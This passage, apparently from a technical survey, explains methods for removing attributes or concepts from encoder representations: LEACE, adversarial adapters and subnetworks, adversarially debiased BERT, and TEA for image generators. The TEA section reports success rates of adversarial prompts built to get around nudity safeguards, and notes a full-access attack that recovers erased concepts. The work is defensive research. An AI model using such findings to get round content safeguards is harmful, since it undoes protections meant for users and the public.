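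The result for display names is puzzling because the self-descriptions seem to contain little name information for H-SAL to remove. On StackOverflow, classifiers predicted the name cluster from the self-descriptions with 27% to 38% accuracy, no better than always guessing the largest cluster (38%). H-SAL may instead have removed something related to the names, such as country, which the classifiers predicted with 51% to 61% accuracy, compared with 35% for always guessing the largest group. Shao and colleagues did not train classifiers to recover the attributes from the cleaned vectors, so the experiment shows that decisions became fairer but not whether the attributes are hidden.

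### What a large encoder requires

Training an encoder adversarially means computing gradients for all its weights. With the Adam optimizer and 32-bit numbers, each weight needs 16 bytes: four for the weight, four for its gradient and eight for two running averages. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 128 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results of each batch. A developer usually has to repeat the training for every new task or attribute, and for every value of λ they try.

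LEACE needs only the vectors from the encoder, so the developer runs each text through the encoder once and stores the vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix takes up 67 megabytes. Removing another attribute from the same vectors requires only new labels and a new covariance vector c.

Training small added modules against an adversary falls in between:

| | Access needed | Gradient training | For each new attribute |
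|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of the whole encoder | Weights | All weights | Another full copy of the encoder |
| Adversarial training of added modules | Weights | Modules only | Another small module |
| Linear projection | Vectors | None for LEACE or SAL | Another matrix |

The added modules save memory and storage, but they save less computing time than one might expect because the adversary's gradient still has to pass back through the frozen layers to reach a module inside the encoder.

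### Modules that can be switched on and off

An adapter is a small network inserted between an encoder's layers. The developer freezes the encoder and trains only the adapter, using the main-task loss and the adversary. LoRA, which Liu, Qu and colleagues used on Llama-3.1-8B, is a similar technique.

In *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (2022), Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues wanted to turn attribute removal on or off for each request. For example, a system should ignore gender when it judges a nurse's biography but may need it to answer a question about pregnancy. With ordinary adversarial training, three attributes would require eight versions of the model, one for each combination of attributes to remove.

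They instead store the changes for each attribute as a separate set of numbers δ, which a program adds to the encoder's weights θ when needed:

- original model: θ
- gender removed: θ + δ_gender
- gender and age removed: θ + δ_gender + δ_age

Training δ uses three losses. The first preserves accuracy on the main task, the second removes the attribute through gradient reversal or an MMD penalty, and the third penalizes the number of nonzero entries in δ so that most weights stay unchanged. To make the third loss trainable, Hauzenberger and colleagues write each entry as m · w, where w is the size of the change and m is a learned gate that can be exactly zero. They then keep only a fixed share of the changes, choosing the largest, and train those a little longer.

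All versions use the same main-task classifier, which keeps their vectors in a common space. This makes it possible to add separately trained subnetworks, but they may interfere with one another if the attributes are correlated.

Hauzenberger and colleagues tested the method with BERT on the biographies, on hate speech tweets with dialect as the attribute, and on tweets labeled with the author's gender and age. They report that it removed the attributes at least as well as adversarial fine-tuning of the whole model, with similar task accuracy. Each subnetwork had at most 1% as many weights as BERT (about 1.1 million), and some had only 0.01%. In one variant, the developer fine-tunes BERT for the task, freezes it, and then trains the subnetworks. This variant worked well when the researchers combined the subnetworks for gender and age.

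### Debiasing a language model before it has a task

The methods above start from a particular task, but Ernst, Marton and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Mitigation for Large Language Models using Adversarial Learning*, tried to produce one debiased BERT for many tasks. They continued training BERT on its original task, guessing masked words, using the opening sentences of biographies. They also trained an adversary, with gradient reversal, to predict the person's gender. They froze the first ten layers, and training took about 18 hours on a machine with a single T4 graphics processor. BERT's original training processed roughly 10,000 times as many words.

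The models then completed sentences about men and women. The table shows how strongly the completions for the two genders differed in sentiment and in regard, the attitude expressed toward the person. The differences are z-scores, and values above 1.96 are statistically significant at the 5% level. Lower is better throughout:

| | Perplexity | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment | Negative regard | Positive regard |
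|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 14.1 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| More training, no adversary | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Adversary, λ = 1 | 9.8 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Adversary, λ = 3 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

Compared with further training alone, both adversarial models reduced the differences in negative sentiment and positive regard. The other two columns show no consistent gain. The drop in perplexity came from the extra training, not the adversary.

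Ernst and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to predict professions from other biographies. The debiased models had smaller TPR gaps than the original BERT but lower accuracy, and balancing the training data gave a better trade-off. Ernst and colleagues froze more layers than usual so that fine-tuning would not undo the debiasing, and this caused part of the accuracy loss. A developer who downloads such a model and fine-tunes it normally may therefore lose much of the benefit.

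### Retraining a small text encoder

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion have a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and a much larger network that generates the image. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains the text encoder adversarially and leaves the image network fixed. This is meant to stop the system from producing a concept such as nudity, even for prompts written to get around its safeguards.

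The labels cost almost nothing here, because they describe prompts and not people. A language model wrote 50 prompts involving nudity and five harmless versions of each. The adversary receives the vector h of a single token and outputs D(h), the probability that it comes from a nudity prompt. The encoder minimizes λ_adv L_adv + λ_pres L_pres, where

L_adv = mean of −log(1 − D(h)) over the tokens of nudity prompts

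L_pres = mean of 1 − cos(h_new, h_old) over the tokens of harmless prompts.

L_adv trains the encoder so that the adversary classifies nudity prompts as harmless. L_pres keeps the vectors of harmless prompts pointing in nearly the same direction as in the original encoder, so that the image network can still use them.

L_adv also avoids the weak training signal that Edwards and Storkey's encoder gets from a confident adversary. The slope of −log(1 − D) with respect to the adversary's raw score is D, so when the probability D is 0.99, the slope is 0.99, compared with 0.01 for Edwards and Storkey's loss.

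Farashah and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three collections of prompts designed to produce nudity. An attack succeeds if a detector finds nudity in the image:

| | What the method changes | Successful attacks | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 92.6% | |
| UCE | Weights in the image network, by a formula | 43.4% | 2 seconds |
| GLoCE | Adds gated modules to the image network | 3.1% | 120 seconds |
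| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 1.4% | 15 hours |
| DES | Text encoder | 1.2% | 90 seconds |
| TEA | Text encoder | 1.1% | 5 seconds |

TEA is about as robust as the two other methods that change the text encoder, but trains much faster. On ordinary prompts, it slightly lowers the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions, from 31.45 to 30.72.

The adversary has to receive every token's vector. When Farashah and colleagues applied L_adv only to the words that name the concept, the average success rate rose to 11.8%, because the encoder also spreads information about the concept to the other tokens. In the Llama experiment on hospital records, race likewise remained readable from vectors that the adversary had not received.

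GLoCE is more selective because each of its modules handles one concept and has a gate that opens only when the image features match that concept. After removing ten celebrities, GLoCE left images of other people almost unchanged, while TEA made some of them less recognizable. But image generation took about 20% longer with GLoCE, and an attack with full access to the model recovered the removed celebrities in 38% of attempts, compared with 4% for TEA.

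The same approach works with larger encoders. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses three text encoders, including T5-XXL, which has several billion weights. Farashah and colleagues retrained all three, and the success rate fell from 42.8% to 7.5%. With each of the two other methods they tested, it was about 25%. They then placed two of the retrained encoders in another image generator, FLUX.1-dev, without further training, and the rate there fell from 66.2% to 24.5%, though the detector had counted some clothed people as nude.

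They did not test attackers who fine-tune the retrained encoder to bring the concept back.
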